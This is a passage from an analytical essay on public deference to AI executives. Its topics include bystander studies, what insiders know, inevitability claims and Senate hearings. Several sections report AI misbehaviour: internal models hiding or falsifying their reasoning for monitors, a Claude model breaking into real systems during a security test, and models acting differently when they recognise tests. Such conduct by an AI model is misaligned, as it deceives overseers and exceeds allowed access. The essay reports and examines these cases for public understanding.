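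But the evidence is not strong. The three studies that measured trust had 152 participants in total, and the differences in the two energy studies were barely statistically significant. In the recession study, even the more trusting group's average trust in the government was just below the middle of the scale.

All five studies were about government, and people's relationship with OpenAI or Google is different. Citizens elect governments and pay taxes partly to have somebody deal with problems they can't handle themselves. If the same process happens with AI, it may lead people to trust the government to control the companies, which would make them passive without deferring to executives. Shepherd and Kay also pointed out that some people react to a threatening issue by learning about it or protesting, and they had no data on how the process develops over time.

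### Other people's calm

In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within six minutes, with a median time of two minutes, according to an account published by Engineers Ireland. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of the groups, according to Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy*. If each person had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as someone alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

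In a third version, two actors in the room ignored the smoke. One of the ten people who sat with them reported it. The other nine kept working on their questionnaires for the full six minutes, coughing and rubbing their eyes (Latané and Darley, quoted in Alex, 2008, *The Smoke-Filled Room*).

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group privately think one thing but wrongly believe that the others think something else. When people in a room are unsure whether something is wrong, each tries to look calm while watching the others for clues. Each then concludes from the others' calm that they know there is nothing to worry about, when none of them knows that.

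Groups can also be slow to act because each person leaves it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Latané and Darley studied this in another experiment, in which students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, 85 percent of students who thought nobody else was listening tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The students could not see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so other people's calm could not have misled them.

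Later research supports the finding that people help less when others are present. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O’Mahony, describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 percent in groups. The research was inspired by reports that neighbours heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in the 1960s and did nothing, but a 2007 investigation found that the case may have been misreported.

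The effect also has limits. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a study by Levine and Crowther in which women said they would be more likely to step in against a man attacking a woman if they were with other women. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which other people's presence made less difference when the situation seemed dangerous.

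Most of this research measured whether people helped, and diffusion of responsibility can explain a failure to help even when everyone judges the danger correctly. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* comes closer to testing how other witnesses affect people's sense of danger. In this Spanish study, 1,558 people imagined witnessing a man's violence against his partner, either alone or with others. Those who imagined other witnesses rated the violence as slightly less severe (6.34 against 6.53), but they were not clearly less willing to call the police. Participants also could not see other witnesses staying calm, so this was a weaker test than the smoke-filled room experiment.

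AI risk is more like the smoke experiment than the seizure experiment, because it is unclear whether there is an emergency. People see their friends and colleagues getting on with life, and thousands of engineers going to work at AI companies. From outside, those engineers look rather like the actors who kept filling in their questionnaires. But the people in the smoke-filled room had six minutes, during which nobody asked them about the smoke, whereas the public has had years of news about AI risk, much of it quoting alarmed executives. Pluralistic ignorance can explain the public's passivity only if people underestimate how worried others are. A pollster could test this by asking respondents whether they are worried about AI, and then what share of other people they think would say they are worried.

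### Status and wealth

People may also assume that anyone who has become very rich and famous must be good at judging most things, including whether AI is safe. Goldman distinguished people who have expertise from "reputational experts", who are widely believed to have it. Wealth and fame could create this sort of reputation, especially among people who have no other way to judge who is an expert.

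Confidence and fluency may have the same effect. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from watching two experts argue, even without following the details. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers might also suggest that a speaker has already thought through the objections. But Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and chief executives get plenty of practice at sounding confident in front of investors and journalists.

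This explanation has the least evidence of the five. Goldman described how people could go wrong but did not measure how often they do. Success in business is also some evidence of competence. Someone who has built a leading AI company has probably shown good judgment about people, money and products, though none of this requires knowing how to control a machine more capable than its makers. Wealth may also count against executives as well as for them. The young adults who distrusted Musk and Zuckerberg in the Generation Lab survey presumably knew both men were rich, though they may still have thought them clever.

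### Officials and companies relying on each other

People often react to warnings about AI by assuming that someone would prevent a disaster. They may not have any particular person in mind, so this isn't quite deference to executives. The assumption is often reasonable, since somebody does inspect aircraft and test medicines, even though few people could say who. People also have little reason to check, because one person's opinion about AI will almost never change what happens.

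The assumption fails if everyone who could prevent the disaster also makes it, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe this has happened. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and regularly meet people in the AI industry who say regulation will fix the problem. They count the Google chief executive's remark about humanity rallying as an egregious case. If they are right, officials and companies are behaving like the students who heard the seizure and could suppose somebody else was already helping.

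This is testimony from two campaigners about the people they happened to meet. They don't say how many policymakers they spoke to or how many disagreed, and they are more likely to remember conversations that fit their view of the problem. They also infer that politicians expect engineers to solve the safety problem, because politicians talk of winning the AI race and nobody could win a race to build something that kills everyone. They admit that the politicians may only be thinking of a race to build better chatbots.

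They also report that an AI policy adviser they know told them that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not seem to believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. This points away from deference, because legislators who doubted those claims could be relaxed about AI without thinking that executives had any special knowledge of how to make it safe.

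## What do AI executives know that outsiders do not?

People who think AI executives "know something we don't" could mean that executives know more about what the newest models can do, how models work inside and whether anyone can control them, what AI will do to society, or what society should want from AI. Executives know far more than the public about what their newest models can do, but their advantage in the other three areas is smaller than people might suppose. Their inside knowledge would justify staying calm only if it were more reassuring than what the public already knows.

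### What the newest models can do

AI companies test and use new models internally before releasing them, so they are the first to learn what the models can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Outsiders had seen hints of these models. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

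The sources told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't show what share of employees agreed with them. But in the replies quoted, neither company denied that the models were hard to control. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

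Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Executives learn much of what they know about their models from staff, so if these employees are right, executives are making decisions with a poorer understanding of the danger than their staff have. Someone who defers to an executive because "the people who build it must know" may be deferring to the wrong person in the company.

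METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has had the closest outside look at this kind of knowledge. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

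Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

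Outsiders would have struggled to see for themselves that AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's internal models.

Even after METR published its assessment, the public could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Readers who accept METR's conclusion are therefore still deferring,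 but to an outside evaluator rather than an executive.

Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that criticising redactions could cost it future access. These ties would be most worrying if METR's report had been comforting. They do less to explain an alarming report, although investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed.

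METR also saw how Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a best guess slightly under 2x and leaned towards thinking that was too high, but said the true figure might be above 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97x.

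The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In this case, insiders knew something that outsiders did not, and it was more worrying than the public information.

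Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of what a company knows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from using more computing power for training and from finding better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, progress in algorithms must have more than doubled. Cotra put it at 2 to 3 times the old rate.
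2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With no extra computing power, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present was 10 times.

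Anthropic employees had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The two numbers are close, but both are rough, and METR's earlier research found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

Companies can also misread their own evidence. In May 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's argument that its models at the time posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed in the end because later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field, gave it better grounds than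 Anthropic had presented.

Anthropic also took about seven months to discover that a Claude model had broken into another organisation's real computer systems during a security test in January 2026. Until then, its executives knew no more about the break-in than the public did. In July, the company disclosed three other break-ins of this kind, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of records that included the January break-in. Staff came across those records in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

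An insider's advantage also shrinks when a company shares what it knows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unpublished internal figures. One is that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could get out of control, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

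### How models work and whether anyone can control them

Engineers choose a frontier model's design and training method, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The company therefore knows how it trained the model, which outsiders mostly don't, but it may not know why the model gives a particular answer.

AI executives have admitted that they do not understand how their models work. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought they were right to be concerned, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Axios made the same point about the whole industry that June, and quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had not solved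 interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells these models, so he had little to gain from exaggerating his ignorance, though he was also arguing for more interpretability research, a field in which Anthropic is a leader.

Amodei hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. Anthropic's researchers later used it to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in September 2025. They found patterns inside the model linked to recognising that it was being tested, and when they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This showed that the model's good behaviour in tests was a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere, which ordinary testing could not have revealed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from trying to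 reverse-engineer models completely to more modest, practical goals.

Another way of checking models has become less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have used this text to catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than humans would be able to trick people.

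METR's October 2026 review is the most direct evidence on whether a leading company can show that its models are under control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

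This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these doubts in its *Risk Report* (2026), which says, among other limitations, that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training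 has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

Outside experts have also looked for plans to keep control of more powerful AI, and found little. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel relied on public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company with a good plan that it hadn't disclosed could still have got a bad grade.

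A company could have a secret method for controlling very powerful AI. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment on the grounds that it would help competitors, and a control method might be just as valuable. But a company that had one would have strong reasons to tell somebody. Regulators would be less likely to restrict the company, nervous employees would be less likely to leave, and customers and investors would be reassured. The company could also show the method to an evaluator in confidence, as Anthropic did with its research data. After METR saw confidential material on safety, it was less impressed with Anthropic's monitoring. This doesn't rule out a secret method, but it makes one unlikely, especially at companies whose leaders say publicly that they have not found one.

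### What AI will do to society

People at AI companies expect much more from AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic published surveys of its own staff and US adults. Ninety-one percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so their disagreement was mostly about how fast it would improve.

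Staff may expect more because they have seen unreleased models and know how quickly each one has overtaken the last. But people who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to join Anthropic, and those who stay work with colleagues who agree with them. The survey can't show how much each explanation contributes. Its questions also covered what AI will be able to do, which is closer to the staff's expertise than AI's effects on jobs, schools or elections.

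Goldman suggested judging experts partly by their track records, and some executives' forecasts are now old enough to check. Altman made a clearly successful forecast in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone would be enough to confirm it.

Amodei's best-known forecast was partly right. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, people were still writing most of the world's software. However, Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. He had correctly predicted what the technology could do for people who knew it well, but overestimated how quickly everyone else would adopt it.

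In April 2019, Musk, the head of Tesla, said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it launched a service in Austin, Texas, with a handful of cars. Outsiders who doubted Musk's forecast were more accurate than he was, even though he had access to all of Tesla's data on how well its cars drove themselves.

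Three well-known forecasts are too few to judge the executives' overall accuracy, and they may be unrepresentative because people tend to remember striking successes and embarrassing failures. They are consistent with the plausible idea that executives are best at predicting what their own models will soon be able to do. How quickly the world changes also depends on customers, regulators, rival products and accidents, and AI companies have no special insight into those.

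Executives also contradict each other. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. The next month Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier AI, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang expected AI to change jobs and create new ones. Altman's remark that AI will change jobs as new technologies always have, which YouGov tested, is closer to Huang's view.

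All three men know the industry from the inside, yet they disagree about jobs as widely as Amodei and Musk disagree with Nadella about catastrophe. Anyone who defers to "AI leaders" therefore still has to choose which leader, and needs a basis for choosing other than inside knowledge. Their commercial interests don't settle the choice either. Nvidia sells more chips if governments and companies embrace AI without fear, but a warning that AI will soon replace office workers is also good advertising for a company that sells AI to offices.

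### What society should want

Even if everyone accepted the low end of Amodei's estimate, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and agreed that AI would otherwise cure most diseases, they could still disagree about whether to build it. Someone dying of cancer might take the gamble, while someone with healthy young children might want to wait twenty years for better odds. Neither would be wrong about how AI works. An AI executive may know the odds better than either of them, but that doesn't entitle the executive to decide whether they should take the risk.

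AI executives know which safety measures are practical, what would be lost by a delay, and what their competitors are likely to do. A public that ignored what they know could easily demand something impossible or useless. This knowledge helps people choose between options, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept or who should bear it. On those questions, an executive's view is one person's opinion, and executives have an unusually large stake in the answer.

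Altman has said much the same about himself. In the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026), the director asked him why anyone should trust him to guide such a consequential technology, and he replied that they shouldn't. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he had said that no one person should be trusted with AI and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. That safeguard failed the first time the board used it. The board fired him that November, but almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

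His reply in the film doesn't make clear whether people should doubt his motives, his competence or just the wisdom of giving anybody that much power. It still counts against the idea that the public should leave AI to those who understand it, since he is one of those people and he rejects the idea.

AI executives have competing incentives, which makes their conflicts of interest harder to correct for than those in the drug studies that Goldman cited. They want investors to think their models are powerful and regulators to think the models are safe. Anthropic became a publicly traded company in 2026, so its statements about how fast its research is going now affect its share price as well as its reputation for caution. Listeners therefore need to consider how much each statement could hurt the speaker. By that test, Amodei's admission about his company's own models deserves considerable weight,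 as do some executives' proposals to slow down, if they follow through.

The same test favours the employees who spoke to Mills. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies or hope to, and would lose money if the best models never went on sale. Some nonetheless argued for keeping those models off the market or for no longer training new ones, so their inside knowledge had not reassured them.

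## Who says that AI development is inevitable, and how have lawmakers responded?

AI executives are one likely source of the belief that nobody can stop AI, since several have called the arrival of more powerful AI inevitable or written as though it were. But people use "inevitable" for at least five claims: that powerful AI is possible, that somebody will build it, that it will come soon, that everyone will have to adopt it, and that its effects are already fixed. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject others, and some of them, even if true, leave the public with plenty to decide.

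### Five meanings of "inevitable"

Powerful AI can't be inevitable unless it is possible, and executives are confident that it is. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, Altman wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", because the discoveries that led to models such as GPT-4 would take the field a long way. Most campaigners against superintelligence agree that it is possible. But that doesn't make it inevitable, because people never build many of the things they could. Altman ignored this distinction in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". According to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, he was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

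The claim that somebody will build powerful AI usually rests on competition. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop or enforce a deal, so he concluded that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, or arguably since people learned to control fire.

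In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop the development of AI that is generally smarter than humans. A reader who accepts that stopping is impossible may never consider the separate question of whether it would be a good idea.

Altman's June 2025 post begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so the metaphor suggests both that superintelligence is near and that it is too late to turn back. Amodei wrote more conditionally that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if its exponential improvement continued, which he said was not certain. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence.

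The claim that everyone must adopt AI can apply to countries or to individuals. In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil applied it to countries in *The future of AI is already written*, writing that a country that decides against using AI "will quickly fall far behind". The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* similarly described the industry as telling consumers to get on the AI train or get left behind. It gave the example of a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if this conflicted with her ethics.

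Barnett and colleagues also made the strongest claim, that to a first approximation "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compared humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. They expect AI to take over virtually all human jobs, and they think people should welcome this.

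Altman and Amodei don't go that far. Altman wrote that society has to decide on broad limits for how people use AI, and that the sooner it starts discussing them, the better. Amodei thought that decisive, careful action could overcome the risks, and that the odds were good. He wanted democracies to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years and use that time to build AI more carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented his essay as a warning to the world, and he described it as an attempt to jolt people awake.

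Amodei also criticised people who believe that doom is inevitable, calling this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He did not discuss whether his own statement that nobody can stop AI or slow it much could also be self-fulfilling.

Even Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that humanity can give up a hugely advantageous technology altogether. Groups such as PauseAI ask for a delay, so the argument is a weaker objection to their proposal than the paper's title suggests.

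### Technological determinism

The idea that people can't choose their technologies is much older than AI. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined this view in an influential essay, *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which discussed Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill produces one with industrial capitalists.

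Heilbroner thought that, broadly, technology develops in a fixed order and shapes the society that uses it. As evidence of a fixed order, he pointed out that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps far ahead of what came before, and that its path is fairly predictable. Barnett and colleagues rely on the same kind of evidence. For example, they note that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876.

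But Heilbroner limited his conclusion to a particular period of history. He thought technology had so much power over society because capitalism had unleashed technical change while the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, how much technology shapes society depends partly on what lawmakers do.

Starting in the 1980s, sociologists of technology attacked technological determinism by studying how particular machines got their designs. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) examined early bicycles. Athletic young men liked the high front wheel, but many other people thought it was dangerous, and the modern design emerged from years of disagreement about what a bicycle was for. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have burned gas but run on electric motors because of the electricity industry's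 influence over consumers decades ago.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology, because investment, equipment and habit later make the early decisions hard to reverse. A technology can therefore become nearly impossible to stop partly because nobody questioned it early on. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. It favoured large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued, many people dismissed the harvester's opponents as enemies of progress.

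Keller points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that academics who study technology now mostly use "technological determinist" as an insult. Keller accepts the label, at least compared with most people, and thinks a moderate version of determinism is obviously correct. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation that somebody has to fund and control, which affects how a society organises itself. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago (2025) rejects only "total" determinism. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, believes that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

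These writers disagree mainly about how much choice people have, and they could not settle that with an AI company's private data. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the best-known debates about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change.

### What AI executives publish

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) systematically studied executives' writing for excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve society's problems. He calls this trust the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, and it includes the belief that progress is inevitable.

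He first listed 19 powerful people in AI: the chief executives and chief technology officers of the leading AI model companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words in which they had discussed the effects of technology or AI on society since 2017. He found 32 and kept two from each of the seven people who had written most, and most often, on the subject. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and three investors, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had written nothing that qualified.

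Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. For example, a sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind would get one label for describing a utopian future and another for treating technology as the engine of progress. He also labelled how writers responded to concerns about AI, such as by dismissing them or by proposing a solution that doesn't depend on technology. He counted labels per 1,000 words, gave the most important ones double weight, and added them up into a "pro" score and an "anti" score for each text. Two measures follow from these:

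adherence = pro − anti

balance = (the smaller of pro and anti) / (pro + anti)

A text with a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33. A balance of 0 means a text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The typical text was moderately in favour of the doctrine, but the range was wide. Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in favour. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against, and a 2024 article by Suleyman on containing AI also leaned against. Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. All except Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged risks, but all 13 then managed, justified or resolved the concern in a way that favoured technology, often by proposing more of it.

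These figures don't show how often executives call AI inevitable, because the label for progress covers sentences that treat technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of improvement. A writer can think technology is the main cause of progress without thinking that anything is bound to happen.

Pérez-Urbina also found that support for the doctrine rose after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the writers' views diverged further. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly against in 2020 to strongly in favour in 2025, and Khosla from neutral in 2017 to strongly in favour in 2024. Altman moved from moderate to extreme support within 2024. Pérez-Urbina attributes the change to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety debate of 2023.

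The evidence for a shift is weak. Only Pichai and Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT's launch and one from after it. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts that most marginalised concerns came out after the launch, but so did ten of all 14 texts, so we would expect three or four of the five by chance. He also warns that a person may write differently for different audiences, which could explain Altman's change within a few months.

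Pérez-Urbina says that the effects of this writing on audiences are hard to establish and beyond the scope of his project, and he suggests surveys or experiments to measure them. His study can therefore show that executives tell the public that progress is inevitable, but not that the public gets the idea from them.

### A sales argument or a sincere belief

Critics suspect that executives call AI inevitable because the claim benefits them. Calling superintelligence inevitable supports the idea, which O'Sullivan rejects, that people need its builders to keep them safe. *Prophets of Inevitability*, which predates the current AI boom, describes technological forecasters as profiting from a claim to special knowledge of the future through lecture fees and book contracts. It also suggests that audiences like such forecasts because they can take comfort in thinking that the future is already decided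 and that they can find a place in it if they hurry. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025), a debate article in the journal *Global Political Economy*, calls AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation" and sets out ways to oppose it.

Companies sometimes use the claim of inevitability explicitly as a sales pitch. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable", then say that Mechanize is hiring software engineers. Engineers who are uneasy about automating everyone's job may find it easier to apply if they believe someone else would do it anyway. Investors may also prefer a product that the whole world will have to buy.

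Inevitability seems to work badly as a message to consumers, though. Axios thought companies would regret telling people to adopt AI or be left behind, because customers don't like to feel they must use a product or face economic distress. Altman has dismissed Amodei's warnings about unemployment as "fear-based marketing".

Executives may also believe what they say. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that people always hold the doctrine consciously, and he suggests interviewing executives to find out how well it describes their views. In 2019, three years before OpenAI had a popular product to sell, Altman was already saying that technology happens because it is possible. Keller, whose essay criticises Mechanize's argument, still holds a moderate version of the view.

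If somebody else will build dangerous AI anyway, an executive who builds it first bears less of the blame, and may even do good by being more careful than a rival. Executives therefore have a motive to believe that AI is inevitable, though their belief may still be sincere. This motive is a reason to examine their argument more closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

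Executives have also made their case directly to lawmakers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it to protect American values.

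Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of 16, but her own list has 21 names. Eight were working in the industry, and she classes two academics, Bengio and Gary Marcus, as belonging to both academia and industry, which makes ten of 21. Including Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and two other witnesses with past industry jobs brings the total to 13, but some of these people were there as critics. Bengio and another witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so the senators heard the case for stopping as well as for continuing.

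Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, who told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Dally said that anyone could get hold of AI algorithms and send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. His argument was about AI that already existed, and it applies much less to future models, which may need enormous amounts of computing power to train.

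Senator Cory Booker used the same image, saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents this as an example of a senator and an industry witness sharing an idea, but Booker said it at the first hearing, months before Dally testified. He may have picked it up from someone else in the industry, or from the many people who say the same about new technologies.

At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of the experts' proposal for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He explained that AI had become a gold rush like those of the Wild West, with no rules and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Leach takes this as evidence that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI. But Blumenthal was describing a shortage of law, which a senator is better placed than most people to address. If enough legislators don't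 pursue a pause because they expect nobody to impose one, it won't happen.

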